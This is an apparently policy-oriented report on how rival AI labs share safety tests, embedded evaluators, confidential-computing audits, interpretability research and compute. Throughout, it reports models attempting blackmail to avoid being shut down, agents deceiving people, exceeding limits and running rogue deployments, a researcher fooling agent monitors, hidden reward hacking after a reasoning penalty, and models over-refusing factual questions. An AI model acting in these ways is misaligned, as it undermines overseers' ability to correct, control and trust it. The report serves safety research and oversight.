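In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. They published the results simultaneously on 27 August, as Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported.

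| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rival models | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |
| Methods | Attempts to extract a secret, conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, factual questions, and 13 scenarios that tempt an agent to deceive | Thousands of simulated conversations run by Claude-based agents, hand-built scenarios, sabotage tasks, and 50 open-ended investigations of each model |

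Both labs relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models, which put the exercise at the second level of access. OpenAI could also read the Claude models' reasoning. Neither lab shared its models' weights or tested an unreleased model. The exercise excluded GPT-5 because OpenAI had not released it yet, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*.

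OpenAI found that both Claude models and o3 scored a perfect 1.000 on one test of keeping a password secret. To test jailbreaks, it asked 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff read the answers and attributed most of the gap to the automatic grader's mistakes. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. In one test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones. OpenAI ran each deception scenario 100 times per model. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of deception, and there was almost no difference between the two companies' models overall.

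*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 on most measures in Anthropic's tests. OpenAI's other three models were worse than the Claude models at resisting misuse, and gave detailed help with simulated requests about drugs, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. Every model from both labs sometimes flattered users, and every one would attempt blackmail to stay in operation when a staged scenario gave it a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. The o3 model wrongly refused about 4% of requests in extreme edge cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

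Newer models have replaced all six, so the scores now matter less than the problems the labs had in producing them. OpenAI had built most of its deception scenarios by looking for weaknesses in its own smaller models, and people had written some of its other prompts against particular models. A rival's model might have had other weaknesses that these tests missed. Some models also detected that they were being tested, which may have changed their behaviour.

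Anthropic used Claude to summarise and score much of the material, so Claude was helping to judge its competitors. Most of Anthropic's tests gave the models tools in a text format that went against OpenAI's recommended practice and may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests required the tester to write the start of the model's reply, which outsiders could not do through OpenAI's interface. Testers who work through a rival's interface can run only the tests it supports, so labs that plan to do this again should agree on the interface's features in advance.

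It is unclear how much either lab learned about its own models. OpenAI said Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, though it valued tests in areas it had neglected, such as whistleblowing. The exercise may have been more useful to outsiders. They have little reason to trust a lab's praise for its own model, but Anthropic had no commercial reason to report that o3 did better than Opus 4.

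The exchange required little from either lab because customers could already use the models, but this also limits its usefulness. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 included a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so an exchange of released models would not have covered it.

### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access

Shortly after the tests, the two companies fell out because OpenAI's engineers had also been using Claude, including the coding tool Claude Code, while they prepared GPT-5. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Anthropic announced on 1 August 2025 that it had withdrawn their access. Anthropic's terms bar customers from using Claude to build a competing product, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. OpenAI called its use of Claude "industry standard".

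Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations despite the ban, American Bazaar reported. The joint safety results came out less than four weeks later. TechCrunch reported that the ban applied to a different team at OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said the two events were unrelated, and Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

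The two kinds of use are still hard to separate. OpenAI's engineers compared Claude with their own models on safety, coding and writing, and the same prompts can be used for a safety report or a product launch. A cross-testing agreement should therefore specify who may use the access, which tests they may run and what they may do with the answers. Separate accounts would also help, because a lab could then suspend the other lab's product team without interrupting the safety team.

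### METR's pilot with four companies

In early 2026 four rival labs, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

METR's lawyers, Neal & Leroy, say METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one of more than 300 pages. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The table shows examples of how METR turned private evidence into public findings, taken from its *Progress Report* (2026).

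| What METR had | What it told the public |
|---|---|
| Information about the models' architecture | The best model at each company can't reason at length without writing its reasoning down |
| Details of how companies monitor their agents | Monitors caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality and could fail |
| Information on how the companies use agents | Agents can finish some projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress is cheap to check |
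| Incidents that companies reported in private | Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits |

The finding about architecture shows how useful a custodian can be. A rival that saw the designs could copy them, but the public needed to know only whether the models have to write down long reasoning. If a model does, staff have a good chance of catching a dangerous plan by reading the reasoning. METR could publish the answer for all four companies without describing their designs.

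METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

One of its researchers also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, testing how well the company monitored AI agents by acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR thinks current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. A rival could hardly have run this test, since Anthropic would have had to let a competitor's employee attack its defences from the inside.

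Some of the evidence came from the companies' own statements. For example, they told METR that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Such training could make the reasoning a worse guide to what a model is doing. METR tested how misleading a model's reasoning can be, but an outsider who visits for a few weeks can't check everything that happened in training.

A periodic report can also miss events that happen after it is published. METR published its findings on 19 May. About a week later, OpenAI's staff noticed agents with forbidden internet access, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. These events were consistent with METR's warning, but METR had no continuing presence from which to follow them.

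### Evaluators inside the labs

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in September that each frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic committed to the arrangement without waiting for other labs, and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators the same month.

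Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The outside investigation supports this. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, but the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training. OpenAI studied that question itself and found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced the behaviour.

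Apollo wants outsiders to examine three things, each of which would expose more of the training recipe:

- Versions of the model saved during training, which show when a bad habit appeared.
- The training data, tasks and rewards, along with records of what the model did, which may show why it appeared.
- The developer's decisions, including what staff did when they saw a warning sign.

The last of these matters because a series of reasonable repairs can do harm. If staff repeatedly respond to alarming chains of thought by training the model on nicer ones, the model may learn to hide its reasoning. Apollo suggests starting with an outdated training run, which would reveal less of commercial value. Apollo hopes to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in persuading labs to allow them.

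Access at Anthropic began within weeks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Its six members use company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can make them remove some sensitive information. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

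A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks at OpenAI testing the system that monitors the company's agents. METR's *Updates* says they found several new vulnerabilities and published an account on 22 October. They had deeper access than a customer gets, but for much less time than a permanent post would provide.

The arrangement at Anthropic had its first big test when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, a question with obvious commercial value. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

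That is a reasonable motive, since a detailed account of how a lab speeds up its research could help its competitors do the same. But readers can't check the reasoning behind METR's conclusions, and METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access could at least show whether another expert would reach the same conclusions.

METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had removed evidence and to say whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. It also published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without the right to reveal removals, a reader might wrongly infer from a sparse report that the investigation was not thorough. Any lab that admits evaluators could give them the same right without exposing its secrets.

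An organisation that evaluates models for several labs is a tempting target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Working on the lab's own equipment reduces this risk because fewer files leave the lab. Evaluators could still remember one lab's methods while visiting the next, so labs may want the organisation to send different people to each.

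Evaluators also need money, and one that depends on a lab for income may hesitate to criticise it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits, takes no cash from frontier AI companies, though it accepts free use of several companies' models. Its director, Miles Brundage, suggests the industry could pool the money, or labs could pay for an audit but not choose the auditor. The question will soon affect more companies, because an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants legislation to cover embedded evaluators too.

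### A test that hides both the questions and the model

Using embedded evaluators still means relying on people to keep secrets. Confidential computing relies partly on hardware instead. The lab wants to hide its weights and the evaluator wants to hide its questions, so both can put their material into an enclave, a protected part of a computer that the computer's owner can't read.

AVERI tried this in the summer of 2026 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and unused questions from a safety test called AILuminate. MINT Research describes the method, which works roughly as follows:

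1. Google and AVERI each submit the program they want to run, with any trade secrets blacked out.
2. Software checks that the hidden parts can use only approved functions, none of which can send data over the network.
3. Both sides approve the programs, and the hardware produces a signed statement of what the enclave has loaded, which engineers call an attestation.
4. The weights and questions enter the enclave in encrypted form, and the model answers the questions there.
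5. The results go only to the party that both sides have agreed on. Here AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, then gave Google a confidential report.

Unlike a contract, the enclave prevents the lab from seeing the questions, so the lab can't record them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test the same way with its own private questions.

The pilot fell short of the design in a few respects. Some of Google's code was too complicated to fit the rules, so AVERI agreed to let it run without full inspection. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. A different company could sign and check it in future.

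Size is a bigger obstacle. Flash-Lite, the smallest and cheapest Gemini 2.5 model, fitted on one Nvidia H100 chip. The largest models need many chips, so the protection must also cover the data passing between them. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters as the next milestone. Confidential computing can therefore protect a test of a small commercial model today, but the pilot did not show that it works for a lab's best model.

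Progress has been fairly quick. In a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, OpenMined used the old GPT-2 model as a stand-in and only five rows of test data. Nvidia measured the extra computing required at under 5%. Most of the expense is in legal agreements and code review, and labs could reduce it by agreeing on one standard contract and one set of approved functions.

An enclave could let the examiner do more than ask the model questions and read its answers. In principle, an approved program could read the model's activations inside the enclave and release only a score. This would give the examiner evidence from much deeper access without showing a rival the activations themselves.

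### Checking an audit afterwards

Even an honest audit loses its value if the lab later serves customers a different model. A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file, can reveal the switch because changing any part of the file changes the string. Nobody can work back from the hash to the weights, so an auditor can safely publish it with the results. An inspector can later calculate the hash of the model in use and compare the two.

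Computers can hash even very large files quickly, so this works at frontier scale now. But the inspector must also establish that the lab is using the hashed file to serve customers, which takes either an attestation from the hardware or someone on site. A matching hash also covers only the weights. The lab might have changed the filters, instructions or tools since the audit, so those need separate checks.

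A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a statement without revealing anything except that it is true. A lab could use one to prove that a certain answer came from the weights with the published hash, and nobody would have to enter the building or trust a chip maker. But producing such a proof takes many times more computing than the calculation it covers, which rules it out for routine use on the largest models.

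### Proving how much computing a run used

Some promises concern the size of a training run. Labs might agree to stay below a limit, or a law might apply only above one. An examiner can estimate the total without seeing the model:

operations = number of chips × operations per second for each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. That is roughly three times the threshold in California and New York. If the lab wants to keep its efficiency secret, the examiner can assume 100% and get an upper bound of 7.8 × 10²⁶. A custodian could then tell rivals only whether the run stayed below the agreed limit.

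Counting operations this way needs no new technology, and records of chips and electricity can support the count. It works at frontier scale for anyone the lab allows to inspect its machines and records. However, it measures computing rather than ability, and a lab with a better training recipe can get a stronger model from the same number of operations.

Researchers have also proposed checking the run itself. The lab saves the model at regular intervals, and an examiner picks some of the intervals at random, repeats the training and compares the results. If a share f of the intervals doesn't match the lab's account, the chance of finding at least one of them in k checks is about:

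1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If a tenth of the intervals are wrong, checking 22 gives a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. If the lab saved 1,000 intervals, 22 checks would repeat 2.2% of the training. In the example above, this would take about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is itself a large training run. The examiner would also need the weights and the training data, so they would have to work on the lab's machines or in an enclave big enough for the model. For now, repeating the training is therefore much harder than counting chips.

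Both methods show only what happened in the run the lab presented. To check a promise about everything the lab trains, the examiner must also account for the rest of its chips, including any it rents from other companies.

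## Which safety and interpretability research can be pooled?

Safety research can produce knowledge that helps every lab, while an audit gives outsiders information about one lab's model. If a researcher finds why a certain reward teaches models to cheat, anyone who trains with similar rewards can use the finding. How much a lab can share depends mainly on how closely the work is tied to its training recipe. The table starts with the research least tied to the recipe.

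| Kind of research | What a lab can share | What other labs miss if it shares only that |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and threat models (accounts of how a harm could come about) | Usually everything | Evidence that real models behave as the theory predicts |
| Experiments on small or open models | Code, data, results and often the model itself | Behaviour that appears only in stronger models |
| Interpretability methods | Software, and worked examples on open models | What the method reveals about the strongest models |
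| Findings about a production model (one that customers use) | What the model did, how often, and the likely cause | The means to check the finding for themselves |
| Alignment methods (training that makes a model act as its developers intend) | The principle and its measured effects | The data and settings that made it work |

Rival labs already write theory together. On 3 December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) also reports experiments that support the framework. Two labs could use the framework to describe their training runs in the same terms without showing each other the runs, but neither could use it to find out what the other's model has learned.

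A lab can share nearly everything about an experiment on a small model, because the model has little commercial value. Rivals can then repeat the experiment and change one setting at a time. But a small model may be too weak to plan a deception, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about whether a frontier model would.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A model's activations are hard to read because each number plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, separate network that rewrites the activations as a short list of "features", each of which ideally stands for one concept. Researchers build one as follows:

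1. They run the model on a large body of text and record its activations at one layer. For each fragment of text this gives a list of numbers, x.
2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list, f, with one entry for each possible feature: f = max(0, W₁x + b₁). The maximum sets every negative entry to zero.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original list from the features: x̂ = W₂f + b₂.
4. Training adjusts W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ to make this loss as small as possible: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f).

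The first part of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once. A larger λ gives a shorter, more readable list of features but a less accurate reconstruction. The model's own weights don't change.

Suppose a layer has only three activations, and for one fragment they are (3, 2, 4). The autoencoder has learned a feature for French text, with the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), and one for cooking, with the direction (0, 1, 0). It can rebuild the activations exactly as 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 2 × (0, 1, 0). The output is "French, strength 5; cooking, strength 2", with zero for every other feature, which a reader could not have worked out from the three activations alone.

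Researchers have to name the features themselves. They read the passages that activate a feature most strongly, guess what the passages have in common, and test the guess by turning the feature up. In May 2024 Anthropic published the results of training autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers turned it up, Claude brought the bridge into almost every conversation.

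Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly. When OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a simpler method detected harmful intent in users' requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and said it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. A negative result like this is one of the best things a lab can share, because it saves rivals months of work and reveals almost nothing about the lab's products.

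### Why each lab has to repeat the work

Any lab can train sparse autoencoders, because the equations are public and the code works on any model whose activations the researcher can record. But a lab may withhold the autoencoders it trains on a private model. In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 and did not release it. OpenAI did publish its code and the autoencoders it had trained on GPT-2, an old model whose weights were already public.

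A rival could have done little with the GPT-4 autoencoder without GPT-4's weights. Each model starts training from different random numbers, so the direction that stands for "French" in one model means something else in another. The rival would therefore have needed GPT-4's activations to use the autoencoder, and it would have needed the weights to get them.

Publishing the dictionary could still hurt its owner. The decoder has one row for each activation in the layer, so anyone with the file can see the layer's width, which is part of the architecture. The list of features may hint at what the lab trained the model on. If thieves later stole the weights, they could use the dictionary to find the features involved in refusing dangerous requests and suppress those features.

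For an unreleased model, then, a lab can share a description of what it found. It might report that a feature connected with deception became active just before the model gave a false answer. A rival would then know what to look for, but would have to train its own autoencoder and do its own search. That can take a lot of compute. If a layer has 10,000 activations and the dictionary has a million features, W₁ and W₂ each contain 10 billion numbers.

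### Open models as common test beds

When a model's weights are public, researchers at different labs can study the same model and check one another's results. Google DeepMind's Gemma models have become a common choice. In December 2025 the company released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of trained autoencoders and related tools for the Gemma 3 family, so other researchers don't have to train their own.

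In May 2025, Anthropic released software for circuit tracing, a method that follows how features inside a model influence one another as it turns a question into an answer. The software works on open models from Google and Meta, so a rival's researchers could check Anthropic's method without access to Claude. By August, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several smaller groups had used such tools to repeat and extend the work, and had jointly published their findings.

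Labs can also share raw test results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) released the answers and scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, or standard tests. The group included staff from Microsoft Research and several universities. Other researchers can now study the tests without paying to rerun them all.

Open test beds may miss the most worrying behaviour if it appears first in models whose weights are private. A lab can reduce this problem by developing a method on an open model, applying it privately to its own best model, and reporting whether it still works. A report that the method stopped working on the lab's largest model would be useful to other labs without revealing how that model was trained.

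Interpretability research can also help people build better models. In 2022, Stanford researchers designed an architecture called H3, partly by testing it on a copying task. Anthropic's interpretability work had linked that task to language models' ability to learn from examples. The benefit was modest, but it came from published research that wasn't meant to improve models.

### A safety method that made models more useful

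Training from human feedback had a much larger spillover. Bucknall and colleagues use it as their example of safety work that also improves performance. Researchers from two competitors, OpenAI and DeepMind, published the method together in 2017. They wanted a way to teach a system goals that people find hard to write as a formula.

A person compares two attempts at a task, A and B, and chooses the better one. After many comparisons, researchers train a reward model that gives each attempt a score, r, so that:

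probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores two points higher than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. The researchers then train the main system to produce attempts with high scores. In the 2017 work, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons that a person made in less than an hour.

OpenAI applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. The new models also made up fewer facts. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same approach.

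Here the spillover was part of the method. People prefer harmless answers, but they also prefer clever and complete ones, and the reward model learns both preferences from the same comparisons. Paul Christiano, the paper's first author, argued in 2023 that other researchers would soon have found similar ways to make models useful. If he was right, publication brought those products forward only a little. Nobody can check what would have happened without publication, and a lab considering whether to publish a method today faces the same uncertainty.

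### Does safety progress track capability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such arguments with measurements. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. They then ranked the same models on safety benchmarks and compared those rankings with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings match exactly, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

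| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that graders prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

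For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first three safety benchmarks behaved much like further capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. A company could score better on those by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

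The result can depend on how a benchmark calculates its score. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy among chat models, because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. Another measure, based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 20.1%.

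Desai and colleagues later found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently, which suggests that "safety" covers several properties that may relate to capability in different ways. They also found that the accuracy score of BBQ, a bias test, correlated more with reasoning ability than with other bias tests. Companies often report this score as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

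*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among about 20 models tested as AI agents, those with more knowledge tended to complete more of their tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in staged scenarios (−0.44). One safety benchmark, which asks a model to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, was easy to fool. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five real models that could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones.

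Wang and colleagues' results also show that small samples can mislead. They found a strong trade-off between two kinds of safety across seven models (−0.64), but it disappeared across 18 (+0.02). Ren and colleagues studied only 26 chat models, all from 2024 or earlier, so their exact percentages may not apply to today's systems.

Other researchers agree that the link is only partial. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that training for safe behaviour made agents much less vulnerable than general improvements in capability would predict. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes early signs in several benchmarks that more capable agents misbehave more or are easier to attack. The disagreement is partly about definitions. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), one could reasonably judge GPT-5 less safe than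 GPT-2, because GPT-2 was too weak to help anyone design a weapon.

These correlations show whether more capable models get better safety scores. A lab deciding what to share needs to know about capability spillover, which is how much a safety method also improves capability. It can measure this by testing a fixed model before and after applying the method. If the method raises resistance to jailbreaks from 60% to 80% and leaves coding scores at 50%, there is little spillover. If coding scores also rise, to 58%, rivals will want the method for their products. Labs could agree to publish both numbers with every safety method, though Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have tended to drop such norms when a higher score was easy to get.

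### Keeping models' reasoning readable

One safety finding is useful to every lab mainly as advice on what to avoid. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that the written reasoning of current models gives people a rare chance to notice bad intentions before a model acts, and that developers could easily lose that chance. Its 41 authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and the UK AI Security Institute, though they wrote as individuals.

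The argument starts from the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer processes each fragment of text through a fixed number of layers, and later layers can't send information back to earlier ones except by writing a word that the model then reads. Any long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the text, where a person or another program can read it. On easier tasks the model doesn't need to write anything down, although it often does anyway.

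Korbak and colleagues describe several ways to lose this:

- Developers might reward or punish what the reasoning says, which could teach the model to write harmless-looking text.
- They might reward polished final answers, and the same habits could spread to the reasoning.
- Much longer training on tasks with checkable answers could let the reasoning drift away from ordinary language.
- New architectures might let models reason at length without writing anything.

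"Chain of Thought Monitorability" recommends that developers create tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results with each release, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to deploy it. Labs can do all this without disclosing their training methods. But the recommendations are not binding, and a lab that rejects an architecture because it hides the reasoning may fall behind one that accepts it.

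A model's reasoning can be readable without being an honest account of how it reached its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test in which researchers slipped hints into questions and checked whether models that used a hint disclosed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time, and R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. Anthropic published this result although it was unflattering to a product it was selling, and other labs could run the same test on their own models.

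Labs need common measures to compare results like these. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains what the reader needs to know). Its tool is a published prompt that any capable language model can use to grade another model's reasoning, so it is easy to share. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) shows why such measures matter. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, nobody knew that the model was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, because the test for that ability didn't exist yet.

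### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026 Google published evidence about the first danger on that list, from its own mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

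Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, reports that terms connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46.

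A lab that only counted mentions of hacking would have thought the penalty had worked. Google could see the problem because it also looked for signs of hacking in the solutions. In a similar run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

The run was small and contributed to no production model, so the percentages may be different at the frontier, but the lesson doesn't depend on them. Another lab doesn't need Google's tasks, reward formula or data to check whether any of its graders see the reasoning, or to compare how often its models hack with how often they report it. By the general test for sharing, the finding is valuable to the recipient and reveals very little.

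Google also had to admit a mistake, which labs are often reluctant to do. It did so in a long report on a new model, using the accident to show why it doesn't normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Labs may find it easier to disclose an error when it helps explain a policy than to report it on its own.

### Paying for research together

Labs can also pay jointly for outside research, as with the Frontier Model Forum's $12 million AI Safety Fund. The UK AI Security Institute leads a larger fund, the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back it, and some of the support comes as computing power. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

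The government institute selects the recipients, so OpenAI and Anthropic can support the same research without agreeing on an agenda. Recipients usually publish their results, which every lab can use, including those that paid nothing.

The arrangement is limited because most recipients work at universities and non-profits and have no access to a frontier lab's weights or training runs. They can develop theory, experiment on open models and invent methods, but they can't find out whether a penalty has leaked into the training of next year's Gemini. More money won't change that unless the labs also give some recipients access, as they have begun to do with evaluators.

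### The findings that labs keep to themselves

Many researchers suspect that labs have learned much more about safety than they publish. *On closed-door AI safety research* draws on several accounts to argue that frontier labs keep at least some of this work internal. Its author is confident of this but much less sure why, and accepts that harmless explanations may be enough. For example, writing up a result for outsiders can take weeks, and a researcher may prefer to start the next experiment. But a lab may also hold back a finding because it is embarrassing or would help a competitor.

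Outsiders can't tell how many results labs leave unpublished, and the gaps can mislead them. Suppose five labs try the same safety technique, and it works at one and fails at four. If only the successful lab publishes, the technique looks reliable, and a sixth lab may depend on it.

One proposed remedy is for labs to share unpublished findings only with each other. Lawyers and press officers might approve a private note to rivals even if they would block a public paper. Some supporters of interpretability research go further and suggest a network of trusted people across organisations who would share freely and promise not to use what they learn to make models more capable.

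Private sharing makes sense for findings that an attacker could use, such as a reliable way to remove a model's refusals. It is much less suitable for findings that could also make models more capable. A labs-only channel would give a training insight to the other frontier labs, which are best able to build a stronger model with it, and withhold it from academics, who could do the least harm with it. A promise not to use the insight would be as hard to police as the Forum's limits on the use of incident warnings.

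The channel would also leave the public dependent on the labs' own judgement. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of whether people could lose control of AI is too immature for that. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring the danger, and a model may do well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to game the test. Outside scientists therefore need to see the evidence itself, not just a certificate from an approved auditor. Cotra has seen such evidence firsthand, having run the process behind METR's report on four companies' internal models.

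That argument applies most strongly to findings about what models do and how well safeguards work. Labs can usually publish these without the training details, as Google did. Where the details matter, a lab could show them to evaluators on its own premises and publish the rest.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would drop the distinction. Its *Plan A* proposes a deal in which the United States and China let each other see all AI research. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), Cotra explains that anything one AI researcher could see, including training code and architecture designs, would be open to everyone, and anyone could run the same experiments. Researchers could then check every safety finding directly. But the plan relies on joint regulation to stop either country from using what it learns to race ahead. Without such a deal, a lab that opened its research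 this far would show its competitors how to build its models.

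## Can rival labs share computing power?

A lab that lends out 5,000 chips for a month gives up the experiments it could have run on them, or the customers it could have served. This is an additional drawback to sharing computing power. When labs share research or incident warnings, the main drawback is what a competitor might learn, because a lab can keep using information after sharing it.

A lab gives up more by sharing computing power when chips are short. Before Anthropic rented capacity from SpaceX in May 2026, it had tightly limited how much customers could use Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers.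 Any capacity Anthropic gave away would therefore probably come out of its own research.

One organisation can get the use of another's chips in four main ways.

| Arrangement | Who gives up money or chips | Who uses the chips | Trade or pooling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying from a rival | The buyer pays the seller | The buyer alone | Trade |
| Jointly owned cluster | All the owners | The owners, or researchers they choose | Pooling |
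| Donated capacity | The labs that donate | Outside safety researchers | A gift if one lab gives, pooling if several give to a common stock |
| Public capacity | Taxpayers, sometimes with help from companies | Researchers who apply | Public funding, with pooling only in the part that companies add |

### Buying capacity from a rival

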